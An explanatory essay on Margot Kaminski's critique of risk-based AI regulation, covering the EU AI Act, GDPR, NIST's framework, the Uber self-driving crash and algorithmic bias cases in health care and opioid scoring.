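# Kaminski's critique of risk-based regulation of AI

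## What is risk regulation, and why did lawmakers choose it for AI?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly treat the damage it might do as a risk to estimate in advance and reduce to a level society can accept. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, published in the Boston University Law Review in 2023, Margot Kaminski argues that this approach is a choice that carries its own values and leaves some things out. She would keep risk regulation but admit its limits, use more of its tools, and consider adding individual rights and liability.

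Kaminski teaches law at the University of Colorado. According to Colorado Law's *Professor Margot Kaminski Named Moses Lasky Professor of Law* (2025), she went to Europe on a research grant in 2018 to study drones and privacy and came away with questions about AI instead. She returned in 2023–24 to study the EU AI Act, and she has served on Colorado's AI Act Task Force. Before writing the article, she had recommended some of the tools it examines, so she is partly criticizing her own earlier work.

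In a draft of the longer article, *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2022) already called the project largely diagnostic, but she also asked whether risk regulation was the right approach at all. In April 2023, she wrote a shorter paper for Lawfare, a publication on law and security. In that paper, *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) makes much the same argument for policymakers, but discusses Singapore's voluntary AI framework in place of some of the European and American texts. She is also blunter about remedies, writing that regulators "are going to have to do better than light-touch risk regulation."

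### What counts as risk regulation

A risk is a harm that has not happened yet and may never happen to any particular person. Formally, analysts calculate risk by multiplying the likelihood of an event by the size of the loss it would cause. Risk regulation is law that aims to prevent or reduce likely future harms across a whole population, usually by acting on a technology before or while people use it. Lawyers call action before a harm *ex ante* and action after it, such as most lawsuits, *ex post*. An expert agency is often in charge, although it may only set a standard and leave companies to work out the details.

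Suppose an employer uses a program to screen job applicants, and the program marks down people with disabilities. A ban would take the program out of use. Liability would let a rejected applicant sue, and a court could order the employer to pay. Under risk regulation, the vendor or the employer would test the program for bias, reduce it, and continue screening. The continued use matters to Kaminski, who describes risk regulation in the Lawfare paper as measuring risks, mitigating them, and then accepting what remains in exchange for some social benefit.

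Kaminski's two definitions differ slightly. The Lawfare paper contrasts risk regulation with bans, whereas the law review article counts bans and licences among its tools. Scholars also disagree about whether tort law (the law under which injured people sue for compensation) counts as risk regulation, since the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. The broad definition covers everything that regulators of drugs, food, chemicals and reactors have used over the decades, while the narrow one fits most of what lawmakers have written for AI. Kaminski's complaint is largely about the difference between these two sets of tools.

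Kaminski sorts the broad toolkit into three groups. One is precautionary measures, which keep a technology out of general use until somebody shows that it is safe enough. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence on a new medicine before licensing it. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, was stricter and in effect banned additives that research had linked to cancer. American regulators seldom ban a technology outright, and licensing is far more common. Kaminski also includes in this group regulatory sandboxes, which let a company try out a product under supervision with some shelter from enforcement.

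The second group, risk assessment and mitigation, requires developers, and less often users, to analyse a system's risks and reduce them. For AI, the usual tool is the impact assessment, in which an organisation identifies, documents and often reduces the harms its system may cause. Some laws require a finished document before release, while others require the organisation to repeat the process for as long as the system runs.

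The remaining measures apply after release and include monitoring, recalls, fail-safe modes and licences that a regulator can revoke. A regulator who relies on these measures accepts that some failures will occur and tries to catch them early or limit the damage. For example, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required companies to monitor high-risk systems on the market and allowed for recalls.

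Some writers reserve the name "risk regulation" for assessment and mitigation alone, a habit that makes the other tools easy to forget.

### The five texts she compared

Kaminski picked five laws, bills and guidelines for their likely influence and for their variety:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, in effect since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people and requires impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data.
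- The draft EU AI Act of April 2021 would have banned a few uses of AI, put duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, and left most other uses to voluntary codes.
- The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations on finding, measuring and managing the risks of their systems.
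- The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in the US Congress, would have made certain companies assess the effects of automated systems on decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and health care.
- Washington State's Senate Bill 5116 would have covered the state government's own automated systems, with some outright prohibitions and a report that the state's chief information officer had to approve.

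All five are meant to catch inaccuracy and bias before they do damage, and most leave much of the assessment to the organisation that builds or uses the system. This is what Kaminski means by light-touch risk regulation, although she traces the texts to at least four different models of risk regulation. Her evidence for a convergence needs some care, because when she wrote in 2023, only the GDPR was binding law. NIST's framework was voluntary guidance, and the other three were proposals. She had found strong agreement among drafters, which is a good sign of where law is heading but is weaker than agreement among laws in force.

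### The case for treating AI harms as risks

Kaminski gives the arguments for risk regulation a fair hearing, partly because she had helped to make them.

The case for risk regulation begins with the weakness of lawsuits. A person who sues over an AI system has to show that it caused the injury, often without being able to see how it works, because the model may be hard for anyone to interpret and the company may protect it as a trade secret. The programmer may not have foreseen the error either, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage a mistake that nobody saw coming. Matthew Scherer, a legal scholar whose work on AI regulation Kaminski draws on heavily, adds that developers sometimes want a system to reach decisions they could not have predicted, and advertise this as a strength. Expert witnesses also make suing more expensive, and many people already struggle to use the courts.

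Another argument for risk regulation is that many of AI's harms are spread over a large number of people, and some have not yet matured into anything a court would recognise as an injury. One of Kaminski's examples is a program that American health systems and insurers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. In 2019, researchers reported in the journal *Science* that the program used past medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients generated lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, about $1,800 a year less on average, so the program rated them as healthier than they were. The error cut the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. It is hard to imagine one of those patients suing, because someone the program passed over would have had little reason to suspect it, and the pattern shows up only when one compares many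 patients.

In the Lawfare paper, Kaminski likens such harms to pollution. Both fall on people other than the company that causes them, both are hard to measure, and in both cases each victim has too little at stake to organise the others. The comparison helps explain why so many writers on AI have borrowed from environmental law.

A regulator who acts before an AI system is released also does not need to prove who caused an injury. The regulator can require a design change that protects everyone the system affects, including people who would never have complained. Courts can push companies toward such changes, but slowly and case by case.

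Finally, rules for AI may have to trade efficiency against fairness for a whole society, which raises the question of who should decide. A judge sees two parties and one dispute, whereas an agency can hire specialists and look at the whole system, and a legislature can claim to speak for the public. Companies also have expertise, and some proposals would use it by requiring them to assess their own products under supervision.

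Most of this argument is persuasive, as Kaminski acknowledges, but agencies face several of the same obstacles as courts. A system that a plaintiff cannot interpret may be just as opaque to an official. Companies know far more about their products than governments do, and it is hard to write standards in advance for failures nobody has imagined. The scholars she cites concede these points. But they mostly did not examine what the law gives up when it treats a harm as a risk, and Kaminski includes herself in this criticism.

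### The Uber crash

Kaminski's clearest example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first documented case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed, was alone at the wheel.

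The official investigation gives a good deal of support to the view that the driver's negligence caused the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In-car video showed that Vasquez had spent about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction by her personal phone as the probable cause. Her lawyers countered that she was only listening to a streamed programme, and that she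 had looked down to check messages on her work phone, as Uber required. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

The other story is about a system that was likely to fail sooner or later. Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to call out obstacles and one to check on a laptop whether the software had detected them. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew to one. Operators working long shifts alone got bored and looked at their phones. People stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, a well-known effect called automation complacency. Uber dismissed some of the operators it caught but did not shorten the shifts. Five days before the crash, an Uber operations manager urged executives to bring back the second operator and run fewer cars.

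The software had serious gaps as well. According to the NTSB, it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, so it waited one second, then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, which left Vasquez a fifth of a second to react.

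Volvo's own automatic braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had turned it off. Kaminski writes that Uber did this to avoid false alarms, presumably so that the cars could cover more test miles. Uber and Volvo gave investigators more technical reasons. They said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to rank competing commands. The board found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs. Kaminski cites this figure as an example of the measurable testing that the risk view encourages. However, the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and made only small changes to how Herzberg walked. In the three runs where the car hit her, it was traveling at less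 than 10 miles an hour, compared with 39 in the actual crash.

The second account is more useful in practice because it identifies things to repair. Punishing Vasquez would still leave the next bored operator in the same car, but if the crew size, the software and the missing brakes contributed to the crash, they can be fixed. Uber did make Volvo's braking available afterward while its own system was driving. Kaminski thinks the second account is in many ways more accurate. The two are also less opposed than her contrast suggests, since in the same report the NTSB blamed Vasquez's distraction first and then Uber's poor safety culture, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. But American law does separate them in one respect. NTSB reports are meant to prevent future crashes, and Congress has barred the use of any part of one as evidence in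 a civil suit for damages over the accident, so Herzberg's family could not have put this fullest account of the crash before a jury.

Kaminski argues that the second telling also has an unstated premise, because describing pedestrian deaths as a risk takes for granted that self-driving cars are coming and will kill some people. Total deaths may well fall, since crashes involving human drivers kill more than 38,000 people a year in the United States. But they will be different deaths, with different causes, and regulators who think in terms of risk can overlook whether anyone agreed to exchange one set of deaths for the other. One objection is that lawsuits don't settle that question either, because a settlement leaves the cars on the road. Regulators who think in terms of risk can also refuse to approve a technology. A state with a licensing system could have told Uber in 2017 that software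 with no provision for jaywalkers was not ready for public streets. Arizona had chosen permissive rules instead, and by the end of that year Uber had forty test cars there, running eight shifts a day.

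## What does Kaminski say is lost when AI harms are treated as risks?

Lawmakers who borrow risk regulation from fields such as food safety and pollution control also take on its habits and known failures, which Kaminski calls its policy baggage. Some of her objections apply to almost any regulator who treats a harm as a risk. Others would be weaker if AI regulators used the bans, licences and lawsuits that light-touch rules leave out. She makes a similar distinction, blaming some problems on the inherent limits of risk regulation and others on lawmakers who keep choosing the same few tools. She counts bans and licences as risk regulation, so objections that these tools would weaken don't apply equally to all risk regulation.

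### Averages

Unlike a court, which hears from one injured person, a risk analyst adds up what might happen to everyone, and this obscures differences between people. Kaminski draws on the legal scholar William Boyd, whose history of American safety regulation describes scientists building their models around a standard human body, almost always an adult white man's. A safe exposure limit for such a man may not be safe for other people. Adding up effects this way also allows a modest gain for millions of people to outweigh a terrible loss for a few, who rarely have the means to organise and object.

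An analyst can partly correct for this by breaking the average down by group, as researchers did when they found the bias in the health-care program. But this only works for groups that somebody thought to compare and had data on. No choice of tools removes the trade-off between the many and the few, because a regulator who bans a medicine also withholds it from patients it would have helped.

### Harms without a number

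The usual formula is

risk = probability × size of harm

and an analyst needs a number for each term. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city's benefits office wants a program to search the bank and phone records of 10,000 claimants for signs of fraud. Each year the program will wrongly stop payments to 2% of them, at an average loss of $500, which comes to $100,000. There is also a 1% chance of a data leak that would cost $5 million, which adds $50,000. The claimants will also know that the city is reading their records, and some will stop phoning a relative or going to a political meeting because of it. Nobody has a probability or a price for that, so the analyst leaves the line blank. The total is $150,000, exactly what it would be if the surveillance did no harm at all.

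A vendor then offers an upgrade that halves wrongful stops by collecting more records on each claimant. The calculated risk falls to $100,000, so the office reports an improvement, although the harm in the blank line has grown.

In the Lawfare paper, Kaminski uses facial recognition as an example. A government agency that wants to reduce the harms of such a system can measure how often it gets a face wrong. It would have good reason to, since Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs performed notably badly on Black women. But the agency has no comparable measure of what pervasive surveillance does to people, so it would probably work on the error rate and not address the surveillance. A more accurate system is also better at tracking people around a city, so here too, fixing the errors may make the unmeasured harm worse.

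Kaminski acknowledges that risk analysis can be done without numbers, and some regulators make qualitative judgments instead. Her objection is strongest against American agencies, which routinely use cost-benefit analysis. One of her sources, the environmental law scholar Daniel Farber, noted in 2011 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk.

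Most of the five AI texts Kaminski compared name fairness, privacy or fundamental rights among the things at risk, but harms to these are hard to test for. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act called for testing against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and she asks how a company would do that for dignity or autonomy.

### Policy choices that look technical

In 1995 Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar who studied the regulation of toxic chemicals, described a "science charade", in which experts settle a policy question and present the answer as science. In Kaminski's example from food safety, regulators had to decide how much of a possible carcinogen people could safely eat. They had only animal studies, so they used a factor of 100 to convert the results to humans. The figure looked like a scientific finding but was closer to a decision about how cautious to be, and few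 outsiders, including elected officials, could have told the difference. Wagner also found that agencies delayed for years while their experts looked for scientific answers to questions that science could not settle.

The designers of the health-care program made the same kind of choice when they used past costs to stand in for medical need. This choice settled what would count as need, even though picking a variable to predict looks like engineering and cost is conveniently already in dollars. A patient who had received too little care in the past looked like one who needed little, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white one to get the same score.

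Forecasting cost accurately was a technical task, and the designers may have done it well. But even with perfect forecasts, the program would have passed over the same patients. Deciding how many people to enrol, and whether to give the places to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most, was a matter of policy. Even measuring the bias took some judgment. The gap in yearly cost shrank from $1,801 to $1,144 when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied the program, held constant patients' particular illnesses and not just the number of them.

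Obermeyer and colleagues wanted a better stand-in for need and did not call for an end to the program. Kaminski cites this as an example of how people come to treat a concrete harm to patients as a risk to reduce. Her reading is fair, but the case also counts against her argument, because it took statistics to expose the designers' hidden choice. The patients had no way to see that choice and dispute it beforehand, and an assessment kept inside the company would not have given them one.

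Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, find such choices throughout the EU AI Act. Before anybody can measure a threat to fairness, somebody has to decide whether fairness means, for example, treating everyone alike or taking account of the disadvantages some groups start with. Somebody also has to decide how to combine different dangers, what to do when two values conflict, and how much risk is acceptable. The Act divides these decisions among several actors, and Orwat and colleagues call for more public debate to give the decisions democratic legitimacy. Existing statutes offer limited help because legislators often wrote them for judges, who interpret them after the event and in the light of a particular case. It is hard to turn that kind of judgment into a general standard for a developer to apply in advance.

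Licensing would not solve this problem, because an official who approves a medicine also decides how much harm is acceptable. It would change who decides, and perhaps whether they have to defend the decision in public.

### Can anyone assess the effect on a right?

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, gives the most developed reply to the objection about quantifying harms. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin whose earlier book Kaminski cites as the opposing view, argues that organisations can assess effects on rights and should be required to. He agrees that nobody can measure discrimination the way a sensor measures temperature, but he argues that an expert can still rate it from low to very high and say whether a change in the system would raise or lower that rating.

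In Mantelero's method, the assessor asks at the start and again at the end whether the job needs AI at all. In between, the assessor rates likelihood and severity separately for each right. Likelihood combines the probability of a bad outcome with the share of the people concerned who are exposed to it. Severity combines how grave the interference would be with how hard it would be to reverse. Mantelero refuses to merge the results into a single score, because good protection of one right cannot make up for damage to another. A credit-scoring system that discriminates does not become acceptable by keeping its data secure. Competing rights may still justify a restriction, but the assessor considers that only after rating the effect on each right.

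This would fill the blank line in the invented example. The benefits office would have to rate the effect on privacy separately, and it could not offset a "very high" rating with fewer wrongful stops. The method does less to prevent the science charade, because someone still has to choose between "medium" and "high", and an expert's rating can hide a policy choice just as a number can. As safeguards, Mantelero proposes relying on case law, involving the people affected, and reporting how confident the experts are and how far they agree.

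Article 27 of the AI Act puts part of this approach into law. The European Parliament added it to the European Commission's draft, so it is missing from the version Kaminski analysed. The article requires certain deployers, which are organisations that use a high-risk system, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. They must identify who is likely to be affected, how the system might harm them, and what the deployer will do if those harms occur. They must update the assessment when the facts change and send the results to the authority that supervises products on the market.

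Parliament wanted this duty for nearly all high-risk systems. The text that lawmakers adopted in 2024 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants is therefore outside it. Mantelero lists other weaknesses:

- Parliament's draft told most deployers to notify the people affected or their representatives and give bodies such as equality agencies six weeks to respond. The final text dropped this.
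- Article 27 does not require deployers to publish the full results. Public authorities have to enter a summary in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.
- The Act sets no specific fine for ignoring Article 27. It leaves penalties to the member states, which can also limit fines on public authorities, one of the article's main targets.
- The EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire, and deployers may treat filling it in as the whole job.

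Experience with the GDPR gives some support to Mantelero's last worry. Organisations have long had to consider people's other rights when they assess data protection risks, and he finds that in practice they give those rights minimal attention. Orwat and colleagues describe Article 27 as an element of "regulated self-regulation", and it does leave the organisation that wants the system to judge the system's effects. Article 27 is a weak test of Mantelero's view, because the Act adopted the idea of the assessment without his method and without much of the outside scrutiny that would make it credible. If it fails, that will not show that rights are impossible to assess.

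### Dangers that nobody has measured

The formula also fails when the harm is large but nobody knows how likely it is. In the Lawfare paper, Kaminski retells a case from Farber about regulators planning a site to store nuclear waste. The regulators knew they had not established that buried solid waste would stay in place, but they proceeded as if the probability of a leak were zero. The rock turned out to have fractures that let water through, and plutonium can travel in water.

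Farber thinks complex systems are especially prone to such surprises. Human height follows a bell curve, so anyone who has measured a few hundred adults has a good idea of how tall the tallest will be. Failures in complex systems often follow a power law instead, with many small events and a few enormous ones. Farber quotes a physicist's illustration: if height followed a power law, most people would be very short, but nobody would be surprised to see a hundred-foot monster walking down the street. A long run of minor failures is therefore a poor guide to how bad the worst one will be. Kaminski argues that AI systems are complex systems of this kind, particularly if you count the people who build and operate them.

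Some legal scholars want regulators to pay more attention to rare, enormous events. Noam Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), argues that current proposals concentrate on immediate harms and neglect catastrophic ones that affect whole societies. Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), want law that governs the technology itself as well as its separate uses. Both proposals would make regulators look for dangers that an assessment of a hiring tool would miss. That helps with dangers people can describe but cannot measure, like the leak from the waste store, but much less with those nobody has thought of. A regulator who concentrates on disasters for whole societies may also pay even less attention to a harm that falls on a few people, so answering this objection could worsen the objection about averages.

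Precautions that don't depend on a forecast seem more useful here. Kaminski lists kill switches, emergency training, and thresholds at which an operator has to shut a system down, and criticizes the AI texts for underusing them. A licensing authority can also refuse approval because too little is known. So this objection applies mainly to regulators who wait for a measurement before they act, and courts do no better with injuries that nobody foresaw.

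### Repairing a system that perhaps nobody should use

Jessica Eaglin, a legal scholar who has written about algorithms in criminal sentencing, coined the term "techno-correctionism" for the habit of trying to fix a technology without asking whether people should use it. Once regulators describe a problem as bias or error, the natural remedy is a less biased or more accurate system. But a program that predicts who will commit another crime learns from records of past arrests and convictions, which depend on where the police patrolled and what legislators chose to punish. Even if the program is accurate about those records, it can let those past choices influence new sentences.

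Kaminski's best example is NarxCare, a product that searches American states' prescription databases for signs of opioid abuse. Nearly every state keeps such a database for controlled drugs. In at least eight states, NarxCare also gives each patient an overdose risk score based on sources such as health and criminal justice records. Researchers have found that the patients such programs flag for visiting many doctors are often cancer patients, who have to see several specialists. The company says that doctors and pharmacists make the final decision. But most states require them to consult the databases or tools like NarxCare or risk losing their licences, and the police use the same data to look for doctors who prescribe too much, so refusing the patient is safer for them. Jennifer Oliva, who studied these monitoring programs, found no scientific evidence that they reduce overdose deaths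 or improve patients' health. Yet the obvious response is to improve the score, and Kaminski observes that hardly anyone proposes ending the programs.

Companies do sometimes abandon a system after assessing it. In 2015 Amazon's developers noticed that an experimental recruiting program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and the company decided not to use it. NIST's framework also lists taking a system out of service as one possible response to risk, but there too the company makes the decision.

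This objection depends more than Kaminski's others on which tools a regulator has. A drug company has to show that a medicine works before the Food and Drug Administration will approve it, and a similar rule for risk scores would have meant asking Oliva's question first. Kaminski more or less says this when she writes that risk regulation becomes more techno-correctionist the fewer bans it uses and the further it moves from central licensing. In the Lawfare paper, she supports banning some "snake oil" that significantly affects people, such as hiring software that claims to read personality from an applicant's expressions.

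### Compensation and what lawsuits teach

Even when risk regulation prevents most injuries, it seldom compensates the people who are still injured. It also seldom offers civil recourse, a legal process in which an injured person can call those responsible to account. Kaminski values that process apart from any compensation, because it treats the injured person with respect and makes people more willing to accept the system as legitimate.

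None of the five texts she examined shields companies from lawsuits, so in principle people could have both risk regulation and the right to sue. But safety regulation has displaced lawsuits before. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices overrode injury claims under state law. Describing a harm as a "risk" can also make it harder to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the same court held that a risk of future harm alone was not enough of an injury to support a claim for damages in federal court. People exposed to a risk may therefore have to wait until they are injured to sue for damages, even when an agency could act sooner.

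Lawsuits also give regulators information. Douglas Kysar, a scholar of tort and environmental law, argues that regulators have often learned from court cases and built the results into their rules. Wagner found that lawyers hoping for a large award uncovered documents that agencies had missed, and the resulting outrage pushed the agencies to act. Kaminski warns that without this pressure, rules may stay the same while the technology changes. The usual alternative is for regulators to keep revising their rules in consultation with companies. This keeps the rules current but risks capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

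These losses follow from using risk regulation alone and would shrink if lawmakers paired it with a working right to sue. How much they would shrink is uncertain, because AI harms are hard to take to court for the same reasons that led lawmakers to risk regulation. Lawsuits also don't always inform the public. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, for example, and the fullest public account of her death came from a federal agency.

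## Which kind of risk regulation do today's AI rules use?

Regulators can do quite different jobs and all call it regulating risk. In the last part of her law review article, Kaminski traces AI rules to four models from other fields. The models differ most in who is accountable to whom.

| Model | Origin | Goal | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | US federal agencies, 1960s to 1980s | Reduce measurable harms where the benefits justify the cost | Companies to an agency, which has to defend its figures |
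| Public disclosure | US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), 1970 | Inform public debate before a project starts | Whoever proposes the project, to the public |
| Inspection by risk | UK Hampton Report, 2005 | Spend inspectors' time where the danger is greatest | Companies to a central regulator, the riskiest most often |
| Enterprise risk management | Corporate practice | Protect the organisation from losses and penalties | Staff to their own managers |

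Quantitative assessment, the cost-benefit method of American agencies, is the main target of the objections about averages and harms without a number.

NEPA relies on public disclosure. Before a federal agency approves a dam, for example, it has to publish an environmental impact statement and let people comment. The law requires the agency to take a "hard look" at the damage but not to choose the least damaging plan, so critics complain that the process requires disclosure but nothing substantive.

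In a report for the British government, Philip Hampton told regulators to start from the dangers they want to control, not from the rules they have. Under this method, regulators decide how much risk to tolerate, score the risk of each firm or activity, and send inspectors where the scores are highest. Hampton also wanted regulators to encourage economic progress and to intervene only when there was a clear case for protection. Financial and environmental regulators in other countries adopted the method.

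Companies practice enterprise risk management continuously to protect themselves from lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It depends heavily on company culture, including whether an engineer can tell a manager that a product isn't ready. Governments can encourage it with guidance, the threat of enforcement, or a promise of lenient treatment.

Kaminski doesn't present these four as a complete list. Nuclear regulators, for example, set detailed requirements centrally, but the drafters of AI rules have not followed that approach.

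### One document, three purposes

Most AI rules call for an impact assessment, so they look more alike than they are. Suppose a company that sells hiring software discovers that its program marks down applicants with disabilities, and an engineer writes a frank memo about it. Under a law modelled on NEPA, the company would publish the finding before releasing the program, and disability groups could object. Under a law that uses the assessment as a weak licence, the company would decide for itself when the problem was fixed and keep the memo on file in case an inspector asked for it. Under enterprise risk management, the memo would go to people who could change the program, and the company would test it again a few months later.

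Kaminski thinks many disputes about AI rules, including some of her own criticisms, come from people wanting a different model of risk regulation from the one the drafters had in mind. Campaigners and scholars often cite the environmental impact statement, but few lawmakers have proposed anything like it. Washington State's bill came closest, with public comment on each draft assessment before the state approved it. The GDPR and the EU AI Act use assessments instead of a licence, and the GDPR does not require companies to publish theirs. In NIST's framework, assessments are an internal tool.

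The models can also conflict. An engineer who expects journalists and competitors to read the memo may tone it down, and a company may decide not to look for the bias at all. Supporters of enterprise risk management therefore argue against publishing assessments, and sometimes against showing them even to regulators. The public also cannot hold a debate each time a company updates and retests its system, so public assessments tend to happen once, before release.

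As a compromise, the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have let companies keep their full assessments private, while the Federal Trade Commission published an annual report and a database with extracts from their summaries.

The worry about candour is plausible, though Kaminski does not measure it, and it is a weaker argument against a confidential report to an official than against publication. She doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf when nobody outside can see the work. The Washington bill and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the two texts that gave the public the largest role, did not become law.

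### The EU AI Act, from draft to law

Kaminski describes the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which concentrated its duties on high-risk systems, as a clear descendant of the Hampton Report. For enforcement, the draft borrowed the EU's product safety system, which covers goods such as lifts and toys. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept this core. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), Kaminski and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, explain how the law works and how later additions fit badly with the original design.

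The Act has three main tiers. The top tier is banned uses, which grew from four in the draft to eight in the 2024 law and include social scoring, reading emotions at work or school, and scraping photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases. The police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. If they run similar software on a recording afterwards, the use is high-risk rather than banned. Kaminski and Selbst call this a cliff effect, because a small change in use makes a large legal difference.

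Most of the Act concerns the middle tier, high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already regulates. The rest fall under the eight headings of Annex III, which cover areas such as education, hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks to an "acceptable" level, test it, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Systems outside these two tiers are subject only to voluntary codes and a few disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

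The 2024 law also lets providers exempt a listed system from the high-risk tier if they decide it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Systems that profile people can't be exempted. The provider has to record its reasons and register the system, but nobody checks the decision in advance. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the exemption gives companies an incentive to put a human in the process, perhaps only for show.

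Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a **conformity assessment** showing that the system, its documentation and the company's quality controls meet the Act's requirements. Either the provider or an outside organisation carries out the assessment. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's safety law, which often requires an outside check. Providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, except that providers of biometric systems need an outside check if they have not followed official standards.

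As a result, an outside expert may examine the AI used in a lift, while a company that sells software for deciding who keeps a welfare payment certifies the software itself. Kaminski and Selbst report that this arrangement led European scholars and activists to accuse the EU of not taking fundamental rights seriously. They find it even more surprising that providers of AI for critical infrastructure can certify themselves.

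They slightly overstate the contrast by describing outside assessment as compulsory for AI in regulated products. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that outside assessment is not automatic, and that manufacturers can still rely on official standards instead if the product's safety law allows it.

**Standards.** The Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy to be "appropriate", but does not specify how much is enough. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. A provider that follows their standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Companies want certainty, so Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the law in practice.

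**General-purpose models.** ChatGPT came out while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. They had sorted AI systems by purpose, which does not work for a model that people can use for almost anything, so they added separate rules. Providers of these models have to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Some models count as posing "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of those models also have to test them, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

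The Commission's AI Office supervises these models directly, without a conformity assessment. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with more than a thousand participants. In Kaminski's terms, this looks like enterprise risk management under a central regulator that focuses on the largest models.

### A hard shell and a soft interior

Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton". Its outside is hard because it binds companies directly and allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking a ban. But much of its substance depends on standards that might be weak or vague. Private organisations with little democratic legitimacy would also make decisions about fundamental rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, legal scholars whom Kaminski and Selbst cite, described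 this as a "constitutional bomb" under the EU's product safety system.

The standards bodies face some checks. The EU's highest court held in 2024 that standards of this kind form part of EU law and that the public had a right to see the ones at issue. The Commission can also reject a standard that neglects fundamental rights and write its own specifications, but Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission has as much incentive as a court to do so.

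They also expect foreign influence on the European committees. Trade rules push the committees toward international standards, which the United States and China are both trying to shape, and NIST finished its framework before the Europeans finished theirs. If the committees borrow heavily from NIST, a law descended from the Hampton Report could end up containing a lot of enterprise risk management.

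Kaminski and Selbst's other main criticism is that the Act treats AI as a product, although many high-risk systems work more like a government office that makes decisions about people. An engineer can inspect a lift, and a regulator can recall a toy that has hurt someone, but when rights are at stake, EU courts normally ask whether someone has violated them rather than look for a measurable amount of harm. The product approach also affects who enforces the Act. Finland's early plans gave a central role to its transport and communications agency, and a proposal in Italy chose the national cybersecurity agency. Luxembourg and Malta preferred their data protection authorities, which have more experience with rights.

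Kaminski and Selbst acknowledge that the product approach makes more sense alongside the GDPR and other EU laws that give people rights and remedies. The Act's own rights to complain and to receive an explanation, in Articles 85 and 86, are limited. They also reject the common American view that the Act is an example of European precaution. Article 1 of the Act lists the "uptake" of AI as a purpose alongside protecting rights, and they suspect that the EU was partly trying to attract AI business.

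### The opposite complaint

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, thinks that the AI Act is not risk-based enough. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the European Journal of Risk Regulation in 2025, he supports regulating by risk but argues that important parts of the Act depart from that approach. He says lawmakers fixed the risk categories in advance, relied on little empirical evidence, and did not weigh a system's benefits against its dangers. Ebers believes that regulators can correct much of this when they apply the Act.

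Ljupcho Grozdanovski and Jérôme De Cooman made a related criticism in their 2023 article *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* They objected that the drafters had defined risk in terms of rights and paid too little attention to facts about the harm AI systems do. Kaminski and Selbst cite them in arguing that the banned list is arbitrary, and add that the bans seem to respond to news stories, such as those about the face-recognition company Clearview AI.

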